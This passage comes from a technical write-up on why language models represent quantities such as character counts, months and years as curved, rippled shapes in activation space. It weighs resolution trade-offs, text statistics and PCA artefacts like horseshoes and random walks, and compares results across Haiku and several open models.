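The months formed a circle in this network too, but such circles depend on how many dimensions are available. With 12 artificial features correlated around a cycle, the network learned a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs and relied on setting negative outputs to zero. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own axis. Natural text gave a similar result, and as the network widened, the months lost their order before the Roman numerals did. Text statistics can therefore supply the shape of a code, but whether the network uses that shape depends on how scarce dimensions are.

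A penalty on large weights also favours the correlated solution. Suppressing interference requires a vector of length about 1 for each of the n features, so the squared weights sum to about n. Projecting onto the m leading principal components reduces that sum to m.

### Two origins for the similarity profile

The co-occurrence theory and the trade-off account of Gurnee and colleagues use nearly the same mathematics. Both start from similarities that depend on distance and get a rippled curve by keeping the largest terms of a Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues measure these similarities in text, whereas Gurnee and colleagues assume a band of similarity narrow enough to keep different values distinguishable.

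How strongly the similarities ring depends on the width of the profile, as with the triangular profile in the toy model. Suppose 150 values lie on a cycle, and their similarities keep only three Fourier pairs of an exponential profile. With a width of σ = 0.5, similarity falls steadily to −0.57 on the far side of the cycle. With σ = 0.1, it falls to −0.36 at 33 steps, recovers to −0.12 at 53 steps and falls again. Text statistics that change slowly with distance would therefore explain a bending curve but not strong secondary bands.

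The exponential profile also has a sharp peak, which spreads some of the variance over many fast waves. Six components capture 80% of the variance at σ = 0.5, and this share approaches only 91% as the profile widens. In Haiku, six components capture 95%, so its curve is smoother than an exponential profile would make it, although averaging over the model's miscounts may have removed some of the fast waves.

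Changing the training text separates the explanations more directly. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for the numbers 0 to 999, whose vectors contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They trained 300-million-parameter transformers on 10 billion tokens. In one version of the text, they replaced every number with a random one drawn from the same overall frequencies. This removed the co-occurrence information but left the waves just as visible. However, a linear probe could no longer recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, which it could do well with the original text.

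Word frequencies alone can produce visible waves, but a usable code for remainders requires more information. In natural text, this information came from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. Networks trained only to add multi-token numbers also learned circular codes, so a task can produce similar geometry without natural text.

It is less clear how co-occurrence shapes a transformer, which changes its word vectors over many layers. One possible link is attention. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds a strong correlation between tokens' co-occurrence and how much they attend to each other on average over a corpus.

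### Points for words and curves for quantities

Seven words can form a circle in activation space without the circle encoding a continuous quantity. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth loop through the vectors for the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B and moved activations around it in equal steps. At an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Adding a time of day to the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the loop, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving along the loop also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

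They conclude that the days of the week behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous ring. The co-occurrence theory is compatible with this, because it predicts only where the vectors for actual words lie, and any curve drawn between them is an interpolation.

### A count that no token names

A character count is harder to fit into the theory because M has a row for each word but none for "42 characters into the line". The word "called" can end at character 42 in one line and at character 97 in another. Its initial vector is the same in both, so the model has to compute the count.

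Gurnee and colleagues found that the model builds its running character count from token lengths. A token's length never changes, so word co-occurrence could still help shape the curve for lengths in the embedding matrix. But that would not explain the shape of the curve for the running count.

One could extend the theory by replacing words with counts and tabulating which tokens tend to follow each count. Counts of 42 and 43 would have similar rows in the table, since a line break is about equally likely after either, and the leading components would probably be smooth waves. But predicting line breaks requires these same statistics. The similarity profile would then come from the task, as in the trade-off account, and the two explanations would be largely the same.

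Prieto and colleagues show that a task can create geometry without correlated inputs. They trained a network to judge the relative position of two US cities, such as whether one lies north-west of the other. Each pair appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22%.

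Haiku's character count is more like these coordinates than like the months, because the model computes it and then uses it in a comparison. The map experiment explains why a network would represent a quantity that no word names, but the coordinates needed there were straight lines. A curved representation needs a further explanation, such as the comparison with line width or the need for resolution.

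Evidence from other quantities also suggests that a model can represent a quantity that tokens don't name. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* reports that linear probes identified indentation and table columns with more than 94% accuracy in three models. The size of a written number, which tokens do name, took up four or five principal components but showed no clear order in them.

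Training a small transformer on randomly ordered words, wrapped at many different line widths, would test whether word co-occurrence causes the ripples in the character-count curve. No word would predict another, but the model would still have to count characters to predict line breaks. If the curve rippled as much as it does after training on ordinary prose, word co-occurrence could not be the cause.

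## Sine waves that principal component analysis produces by itself

The trade-off account and the co-occurrence theory both predict wave-shaped components, but almost any process that gives nearby values similar vectors would produce them too. PCA turns smoothly varying data into sine waves of rising frequency, whatever made the data smooth. A spiral in a PCA plot may therefore be very weak evidence of what shaped the representation, whether a task, a text or something else.

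### Why smooth data give waves

The positions of the 150 counts along each principal component form a rescaled eigenvector of the table of inner products between the centred vectors. The derivation for the circular toy model therefore also applies to PCA. If similarity depends only on distance and decreases gradually with it, the components are roughly sine waves, starting with the lowest frequency.

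This argument doesn't involve neural networks. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) relates principal components to Fourier modes for physical systems that obey the same rules at every point of a regular grid. Dyer and Kording point out that PCA of ordinary photographs, which vary smoothly across space, also gives Fourier components.

Shifts in time can produce waves too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all produce the same bump of activity z(t), but with a small delay or advance τᵢ because the recordings come from different sessions. If neuron i has strength aᵢ, its response is

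aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

One component would describe the whole population if there were no shifts, but the shifts make PCA find further components that resemble the derivatives of the bump. The first derivative crosses zero once and the second crosses it twice, so the components look like waves of rising frequency. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) demonstrates the effect for both smooth signals and shifted ones, and the original signals need not oscillate for it to occur.

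The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also have tuning curves that are shifted, overlapping humps. PCA of their activities would give roughly wave-shaped components even if the model never used waves as such.

### A random walk worked through

Suppose a point in a space with thousands of dimensions takes 149 independent random steps, one for each count after the first. Random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so we can treat the steps as exactly perpendicular and give each a length of 1. The squared distance between its positions at counts b and c is then |b − c|, as on the Wiener spiral.

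Let G be the table of inner products after subtracting the average of the 150 points. Its eigenvectors follow in four steps:

1. Taking differences between successive points recovers the steps of the walk. Each step has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with every other step.
2. Taking differences along both the rows and the columns of G therefore gives the identity matrix. For lists of numbers that average to zero, this makes G the inverse of the operation that replaces each entry w_c with 2w_c − w_{c−1} − w_{c+1}. At either end, the missing neighbour takes the same value as the end entry.
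3. Applied to the wave cos(πk(c − ½)/150), that operation returns the same wave multiplied by 2(1 − cos(πk/150)). The wave also satisfies the rule at the ends.
4. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of G, with eigenvalue

λ_k = 1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/150))) ≈ (150/πk)²

Component k completes k/2 cycles over the range and accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three components account for about 61%, 15% and 7%. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The third component adds another bend.

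In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived the same eigenvalues and simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The walk's projections closely matched the predicted Lissajous curves.

The walk occupies 149 dimensions and never repeats a direction. A plot of its first three principal components is an accurate projection that keeps 83% of the variance, and in it the points lie along a smooth, winding curve. But it would be a mistake to infer from the plot that the walk has only a few dimensions, or that something designed its bends.

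The share of variance in the leading components doesn't distinguish Haiku's mean vectors from a random walk either. Six components hold 95% of the variance of Haiku's mean vectors and 91% of the variance of this walk. But if each step of the walk also repeats 70% of the previous one, the same formula, corrected for this momentum, gives about 95%.

### Votes, genes and training runs

Statisticians call the two-dimensional version of this pattern the horseshoe effect. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes studied it in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, which places points so that the distances between them match a given table as closely as possible. When the table holds ordinary straight-line distances, the method gives the same result as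 PCA.

The distance between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. Because small distances are more informative than large ones, the researchers replaced each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which levels off as d grows. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

Diaconis and colleagues explain the curves with a model in which members stand on a line and each bill divides them at one point, with one side voting yes and the other no. The further apart two members stand, the more bills they disagree on. This is the same as the earlier code, in which each count switches one more coordinate, except that either side of the dividing point can be the one that votes yes. The plot still bends, even though a single number, the member's position on the line, determines all of that member's votes.

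They also suggest why horseshoes are so common. Their table belongs to a class of matrices, called totally positive, whose first component rises steadily and whose second has a single peak, so plotting one against the other always gives a horseshoe.

The order along the curves mostly matched an advocacy group's ratings of how liberal each member was, except that it separated two groups of relatively liberal Republicans who had voted differently. A horseshoe can therefore be good evidence for an ordering even when its bend has no political meaning.

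Geneticists had drawn stronger conclusions from the waves. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the principal components of human gene frequencies across continents, and researchers took the gradients and waves on these maps as evidence of major ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that similar patterns arise without such migrations.

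Ten independent simulations modelled populations on a 31 × 31 grid that exchanged migrants at a constant, uniform rate. The first two principal components were consistently gradients at right angles, and the next two were usually a saddle and a mound. In four of the runs, the first component had the same north-west to south-east gradient.

Novembre and Stephens also analysed greenish warblers, birds that live in a ring around the Tibetan Plateau but do not interbreed where the ends of the ring meet. In data on 62 genetic markers, the first component followed a bird's position along the ring and the second followed its distance from the middle, so the two together formed a horseshoe. The third had no clear relationship to geography, which matches their simulations of small data sets, where noise hides the faster waves.

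Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found the same shapes in the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. They treated the full list of parameters at each training step as a point. For 1,500 steps in the middle of training, the PCA plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component accounted for more of the variance because the parameters kept moving in a consistent direction. The shape of the plot is therefore weak evidence about what the network was learning.

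PCA produces clear waves only when similarity between points persists over a sizeable part of the range. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein pulled a simulated walk back towards the origin by 10% at every step, the waves became unrecognisable over 1,000 steps. Points soon lost their similarity to earlier ones, so the leading eigenvalues were nearly equal and chance determined how PCA mixed and ordered the components.

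### How subtracting the mean changes similarities

The random walk has wave-shaped components but its similarities don't ring, so a similarity matrix can provide evidence that a PCA plot can't. First, however, we need to separate the effect of centring. If K(b, c) is the inner product of two vectors, subtracting the average vector changes it to

K(b, c) − m_b − m_c + m

where m_b and m_c are the averages of rows b and c, and m is the average of the whole table. Every row of the new table averages zero. Because its diagonal entries are positive, other entries must be negative. A negative dip in centred similarities is therefore guaranteed, and it is not evidence of ringing.

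On a circle, all the row averages are equal, so centring lowers every inner product by the same amount and cannot create a rebound. On an interval, rows near the ends have lower averages, so centring lowers their entries less. With the triangular profile of width 15 used earlier, centring lowers the inner product of two distant values from 0 to −0.10 in the middle of the range, but only to −0.01 when the values are at opposite ends. So centring can slightly brighten the far corners of a heat map.

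Centring can't make those corners positive if similarity falls steadily with distance. For the two end values, the formula gives their original similarity minus a weighted average of the similarities at all distances. The original similarity is the lowest of those being averaged, so the result is at most zero. In the random walk, the centred cosine similarity to count 1 crosses zero near count 64, falls to −0.61 about three-quarters of the way along, and rises only to −0.50 at count 150.

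Centring also changes the components, although Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein treat it as having no effect. If the walk starts at the origin and we don't centre it, the first three components are sines with ¼, ¾ and 1¼ cycles instead of cosines with ½, 1 and 1½. The first component then holds 81% of the total squared length, whereas with centring it holds 61% of the variance.

### Evidence that escapes the objection

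The ringing that Gurnee and colleagues found among Haiku's feature decoders doesn't depend on PCA. As distance grows, the similarity between decoders falls and then becomes clearly positive again. Smoothness alone wouldn't produce that rise if similarity simply decayed with distance.

Haiku's similarities form bands parallel to the diagonal of the heat map, which means that they depend mainly on the distance between counts. A random smooth curve confined to a few dimensions, which is a remaining alternative, would produce irregular patches instead. Two random directions in six dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.4, so distant parts of such a curve would sometimes be similar by chance.

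The objection also doesn't apply to the interventions on Haiku, because PCA can't make a model change its prediction of a line break. But these interventions don't test the ripples separately.

The boundary heads provide more specific evidence. They shift the count curve relative to the line-width curve, and Haiku's linear map does this on curves that are close to six-dimensional. The existence of such a map would mean little in a larger space. If 150 vectors are linearly independent, as they are for a random walk that starts away from the origin, some matrix sends each one to the next.

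One could test the shift further by using only counts up to 100 to fit a linear map that adds eight characters, then applying the map to higher counts. The map would keep working on a curve made of a few Fourier pairs but fail on a random walk, because the later steps of the walk go in new directions. Holding out scattered counts would be a weaker test, because any smooth curve allows interpolation between neighbours.

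### Choosing a null comparison

A null comparison repeats an analysis on data that lack the structure in question. Pure noise is not an adequate comparison here. Novembre and Stephens simulated 50 individuals along a line of 100 populations and applied a standard significance test to the components. Twelve components were significant, although the only structure in the data came from position along a single line.

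*A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) raises a similar problem for Mapper, a method that summarises a cloud of points as a graph. Earlier tests compared the graphs with noise spread equally in all directions, so an unusual graph might reflect only the data's covariance, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. The paper proposes comparing the graphs with a single population that has the same covariance as the data.

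In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested for ripples in scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov extracted a ten-dimensional map of blood and immune cell types from the model and tested it on two sets of cells. Apart from the two main components, all eight axes varied periodically in the first set, and five did in the second. None did in a covariance-matched null, which is synthetic data with the second set's mean and covariance. Kendiukhov concludes that the ripples are real geometric structure.

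The comparison makes noise an unlikely explanation but doesn't exclude the horseshoe effect, because matching the mean and covariance of a cloud of points doesn't preserve any smooth order among them. Kendiukhov had also trained the map to match distances between stages of cell development, which may have introduced such an order. The ripples were also small. In a three-dimensional view of the second set, a flat plane explained 99.25% of the variance. The periodic part explained 17% of what remained after removing the plane and a smooth bend, which is at most 0.13% of the total. Kendiukhov found no biological meaning for the ripples.

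The table lists what several comparisons would exclude for a character count.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with the same mean and covariance | Spread in each direction | A shapeless cloud of points |
| Shuffled count labels | The activations themselves | A chance link between activations and counts |
| Components fitted to half the tokens and tested on the rest | The model and the kind of text | Sampling noise in the averages |
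| Random smooth curves | Order and short-range similarity | The horseshoe effect |

Only the last comparison answers the objection about smoothness. To build it for Haiku, one would measure how quickly similarity falls over the first ten or so counts, then generate many random curves with the same initial fall in about the same number of dimensions. Each curve would go through the same averaging and PCA as the real activations. The test would be whether Haiku's rebound is higher, and its bands more regular, than in nearly all the random curves. Matching the entire 150 × 150 similarity matrix would make the test useless, because the random curves would then have the same ringing as the data.

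## Comparisons with other models and other quantities

If rippled curves come from a trade-off between resolution and the number of dimensions, one should be able to predict roughly how much other models and other quantities will ripple. The account that Gurnee and colleagues give for Claude 3.5 Haiku leads to four predictions:

- A quantity with a larger range should bend more, provided the model needs the same resolution throughout. In the circular toy model, with a band of similarity 15 values wide, five dimensions keep 47% of the vectors' squared length for 150 values and 78% for 75 values. A shorter range loses less in the cut to five dimensions, so it should ring less.
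- Finer resolution over the same range should take more dimensions and produce more bends.
- At a fixed resolution, extra dimensions should make the rings shallower.
- The vectors for all values should have about the same length, because long vectors are the main objection to a straight line.

A code with finer resolution and more dimensions than another could show either more or less ringing, so a good comparison has to measure resolution, number of dimensions and ringing separately.

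### Character counts in seven open models

In February 2026, a team from T-Tech published *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats part of the Haiku study on seven models with public weights. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last line break. They fitted a linear probe for this count at every layer, then ran PCA on the average activation for each count at the layer with the highest R².

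For four of the models, the team also measured how the curve turns in the plane of its first two principal components. The fitted period is the number of characters the curve would need for one full turn. They give the periods in tokens, but the positions are character counts.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Fitted period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 155.1 |
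| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 154.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | 154.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | Not fitted |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | Not fitted |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | Not fitted |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 177.1 |

The first three components explain 94–98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, whereas Haiku's curve needs six to reach 95%. GPT-2's lower share is consistent with noise and isn't evidence of more rippling. Its next three components add only 3 percentage points, and the remaining 18% is spread thinly over many others.

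GPT-2 also does poorly, with its four sizes predicting only 12–20% of the line breaks, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m and 78% for Gemma-2-9B. The largest GPT-2 did much worse than the far smaller Pythia-410m, so the team suspects that exposure to formatted text matters more than size. A model can predict line breaks fairly well even when its linear probe is weak. The Gemma-3 models predicted 64–75% of the breaks, although the probe for Gemma-3-4B reached an R² of only 0.491.

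The table offers some support for the prediction about resolution. Among the six models other than GPT-2, those with more accurate probes tend to have more variance outside the first three components, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Six models from four families are a small sample, and the differences are only a few percent of the variance. Still, Haiku fits the pattern, with a probe R² of 0.985 and more dimensions than any of the six.

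The dictionary features also resemble Haiku's. In Llama, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, the team took the 20 features whose average activity varied most with the count. The features' peaks covered almost the whole range of counts, and many features had only one peak. For example, one Llama feature peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma feature near 69. Automatically generated descriptions often missed what these features track.

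### A period that PCA would produce anyway

The periods near 155 suggest that the curve makes about one turn over a range of 150 characters, but PCA gives a similar answer for almost any smooth curve. The first two components of the random walk in the previous section, plotted against each other, form an arch around the average of the points. Measured from that average, the walk turns through about 233° from start to finish.

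T-Tech's method gives a period of about 184 characters for that random walk, and a straight line fits the angle with an R² of 0.98. If the first two components had equal variance, the period would be about 170 and the R² 0.99. For Llama, T-Tech reports a period of 154.7 and an R² of 0.983. Llama's curve turns a little further than the random walk's, but a good fit with a period close to the range is weak evidence for a helix.

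The average turn per step supports the same conclusion. For Llama it is 1.94°, which adds up to only 0.80 of a full turn, while the fitted period implies 0.97. The two totals differ because the fit gives more weight to the middle of the range, where the angle changes fastest. The random walk shows the same discrepancy.

The team also reports that the curves turn anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2. This difference has no meaning, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and flipping one axis reverses the direction.

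A longer range would provide a better test. If the code contained a circle with a period of 155 characters, it would go round the same circle a second time on lines of 300 characters, whereas a random walk would move off in new directions.

### Why these curves ripple less than Haiku's

T-Tech used one line width, while the Haiku study used 28. This affects the average activations, though not how the model encodes the count, since its weights are the same for any test text. At a single width of 150, the characters remaining always equal 150 minus the characters so far, so the average for a count of 140 also includes any signal that the line is about to end. In Haiku, the characters remaining have their own curve, and mixing widths partly separates it from the count. In the open models, a strong end-of-line signal could account for much of the variance and make the ripples look small.

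The choice of layer may matter too. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations after layer 2, whereas T-Tech's best layers ranged from 3 to 18. By those layers, a model may have begun to combine the count with other quantities. A linear probe also works better at layers where the count advances along a single direction, which aren't necessarily the layers where the curve bends most.

The open models may also count less accurately. For evenly spread counts, an R² of 0.868 corresponds to a typical error of about 16 characters, compared with 5 for Haiku. If the probe's error reflects the model's own miscounting, averaging would shrink a wave that repeats every 50 characters to 14% of its height, compared with 82% for Haiku. Ripples that are clear in Haiku's averages could therefore be almost invisible in Gemma's.

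If the end-of-line signal is hiding ripples, using several widths would reveal more of them, but it wouldn't help if the models miscount. T-Tech published no similarity matrices for the mean vectors, so it is unclear whether the open models' codes ring at all.

### Brackets, tables and the size of numbers

The open models represent the same quantity as Haiku. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (July 2026) tests other quantities, all with small ranges, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. One is the size of a written number, labeled by its power of ten, so 42 has the label 1 and 4,200 has the label 3.

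| Quantity | Values | Components for 90% of variance | Best score on held-out tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation | 0 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 1 to 4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a written number | 0 to 8 | 4 to 5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

If one component holds over 90% of the variance, the averages for bracket depth and table columns lie close to a straight line, although the study describes these results as a replication of Haiku's curve. A nearly straight line supports the trade-off account better than another rippled curve would have, because the account predicts little bending for ranges this small.

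Bracket depth is weak support, however. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activation for depth 0 points in its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One outlier is enough to give the first component a very high share of the variance. If ten of the eleven averages coincided exactly, that component would hold all the variance, and the model would distinguish only "outside any brackets" from "inside". The bracket probes also got at least 99% of their training examples right but little more than half of the held-out ones.

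The size of written numbers seems to contradict the prediction about range. It has no more values than the table columns do, yet its averages occupy four or five dimensions and show no clear order. The study describes this as the absence of a coherent curve despite strong linear decodability, but the decoding is strong only on the training data, where R² exceeds 0.93. On held-out numbers, the best R² in any model is 0.69, and in the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B the probe does worse than always guessing the average.

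Gemma could represent magnitude well and still produce this negative result, for several reasons. It reads a number digit by digit, so its activations at the first digit can't depend on how many more follow. The label 3 covers numbers from 1,000 to 9,999, which in web text include years, prices and populations, so their average activation may reflect those subjects more than the numbers' size. Very large numbers are also rare, so some of the nine averages probably come from few examples. A fairer test would use made-up sentences in which only the number changes, and would read the activations after its last digit.

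The result shows that the number of components doesn't measure rippling, since four or five dimensions can hold either an ordered curve or an unordered scatter of nine points. It also shows a limit of the trade-off account, which describes a good code for a number the network needs to use but doesn't predict that the network will have a code for every number researchers can label.

The study gives a different explanation for its results, which is that a quantity gets a simple one-dimensional arrangement when the model can compute it from the current token alone. This doesn't fit bracket depth or table columns well, since an opening bracket looks the same at every depth and a cell's text doesn't reveal its column. According to the study, its bracket labels happened to correlate with particular characters.

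It also measured how much each attention head's query map changes the distances between the averages. The largest change for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models, on a scale where 0 means the distances before and after are perfectly correlated. But a pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so a head that slides the curve along itself, as Haiku's boundary heads approximately do, could score close to zero. The measure therefore doesn't test whether other quantities share this property.

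### Earlier sightings

Researchers had seen curved codes before the Haiku study. In 2023, Adam Yedidia reported that GPT-2's position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the text, form a helix. Engels and colleagues described circles for the days of the week and the months in a paper first posted in 2024. Liv Gorton reported curves in the curve detectors of InceptionV1 the same year, and Modell and colleagues found curves for years, dates and colours in 2025. These cases make it unlikely that curved codes are limited to character counting or to one model. But the evidence comes mostly from plots, and none of these studies varied the range of a quantity while keeping everything else fixed.

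Later work replaced some of the plots with measurements. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studied the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 in Llama 2-7b. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's method also searches for the target, by finding the smooth function of the year that a linear readout can predict best, then the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

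The most predictable function was close to the year itself, but linear readouts could also predict other functions of the year on held-out works. Modell rotated the five most predictable functions so that each was near zero for most years. The rotated functions separated the decades, with held-out R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. This is direct evidence that the representation contains more than a steady change with the year.

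The decades may come partly from using five functions. By the earlier formula for a circle, a constant and five waves over 70 years can't form a bump that falls to zero less than about 12 years from its centre. Rotating five smooth functions would produce humps of roughly that width even if decades had no special status in the model.

In some models decades do matter, because people write years in decimal. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained several kinds of sparse dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B. Most learned features that respond to a year's last digit and so activate on every tenth year. Such features make 1964 and 1974 similar, which would look like ringing in a similarity matrix. The trade-off account doesn't explain why the period would be exactly ten years.

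### Steering along the curve

In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually from one average to another, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, and showed in plots that the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. The following month, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues made a numerical comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

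They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. For each pair of answers, they compared the distance along the output curve with the distance between the activations, measured both along the activation curve and in a straight line.

| Quantity | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
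|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The low values in the last column suggest more than a simple bend. If the twelve months lay evenly around a plain circle, the straight-line distances between them would still correlate at 0.97 with the distances around it. At a correlation of 0.53, the distance between two months is a poor guide to how far apart they are in the year, as would happen if each month had almost its own axis. That makes sense near the end of the network, where the model has to choose among separate output tokens, but it may be weaker evidence of how earlier layers represent the quantity.

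Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar contrast when they steered activations. Moving an activation along the curve shifted probability from each day to the next, while moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. Near the midpoint of some straight paths, unrelated words together received more probability than any single answer.

Gupta and colleagues saw step-like changes when they steered around the weekday loop at an early layer, and smoother changes at layer 28. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the space between two days represents the time of day, because mentioning an early hour shifted a day's vector towards the previous day. But Gupta and colleagues found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They could change the model's predicted hour by one to two hours, but only by moving the activation off the loop.

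A quantity that varies continuously is a better test, because intermediate points on its curve should correspond to intermediate values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. The average activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 formed a curve.

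Moving halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 gave predictions centred on 500 but far too spread out. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the correct value. No single token in the prompt states the mean, so the model has to work it out, as it does the character count.

Their probes also provide evidence about the link between resolution and the number of dimensions. Accuracy at identifying the mean rose from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last, and the number of dimensions that the probe directions occupied increased over most of the network. The relationship isn't strict, because the number of dimensions fell at the last layer, where accuracy was highest.

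Modell added vectors for target years to the activations at the end of a title. This made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the target, with the largest effects between layers 8 and 14. The result shows that the model uses these directions, but the experiment didn't compare a curve with a line, and a straight code might have worked as well. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compares curved and straight paths for other concepts and reports that curved paths had a larger advantage where the activations were more strongly curved.

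A straight path would also fail if the true curve were a simple arc, so these results support curvature more than rippling. One could test the ripples by steering along a smoothed curve that keeps only the first two or three components. If the model's outputs were just as natural as on the full curve, the finer bends would have little effect on behaviour.

### Which predictions have numbers behind them

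| Prediction | Measured | Judged from plots |
|---|---|---|
| More bending for a larger range | Component counts for different quantities, with range never varied alone | Shapes of the curves |
| More dimensions for finer resolution | Probe accuracy and variance shares in six open models; layers of Llama-3.2-1B | Tuning curves of features |
| Shallower rings with more dimensions | Simulations and calculations only | Similarity matrices from Haiku's layers |
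| Roughly equal vector lengths | Neither T-Tech nor the study of ordered quantities reports lengths | None |

The prediction about vector lengths would be the easiest to check, since it requires only the mean activation vectors. Once the overall average is subtracted, vectors on a straight line are longest at the two ends of the range and shrink almost to nothing in the middle. On the one-turn helix that Todd and colleagues used as a training target, the vectors at the ends are only about 11% longer than those in the middle. They found a good fit to that helix, but they measured it in the outputs of probes trained to produce the helix's coordinates. Such probes can rescale each direction, so the fit doesn't establish which shape the activations themselves have.

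Testing the effect of range requires keeping the model, layer and quantity fixed. One way is to wrap the same documents at several widths up to 40 characters, then repeat with maximums of 80, 160 and 320. This would change the range and little else. Each range must include a mix of widths to keep the character count separate from the space remaining. Ideally, the test would also measure how accurately the model counts at each range. If accuracy falls as lines get longer, the curve could keep the same number of bends over a larger range without contradicting the trade-off account.
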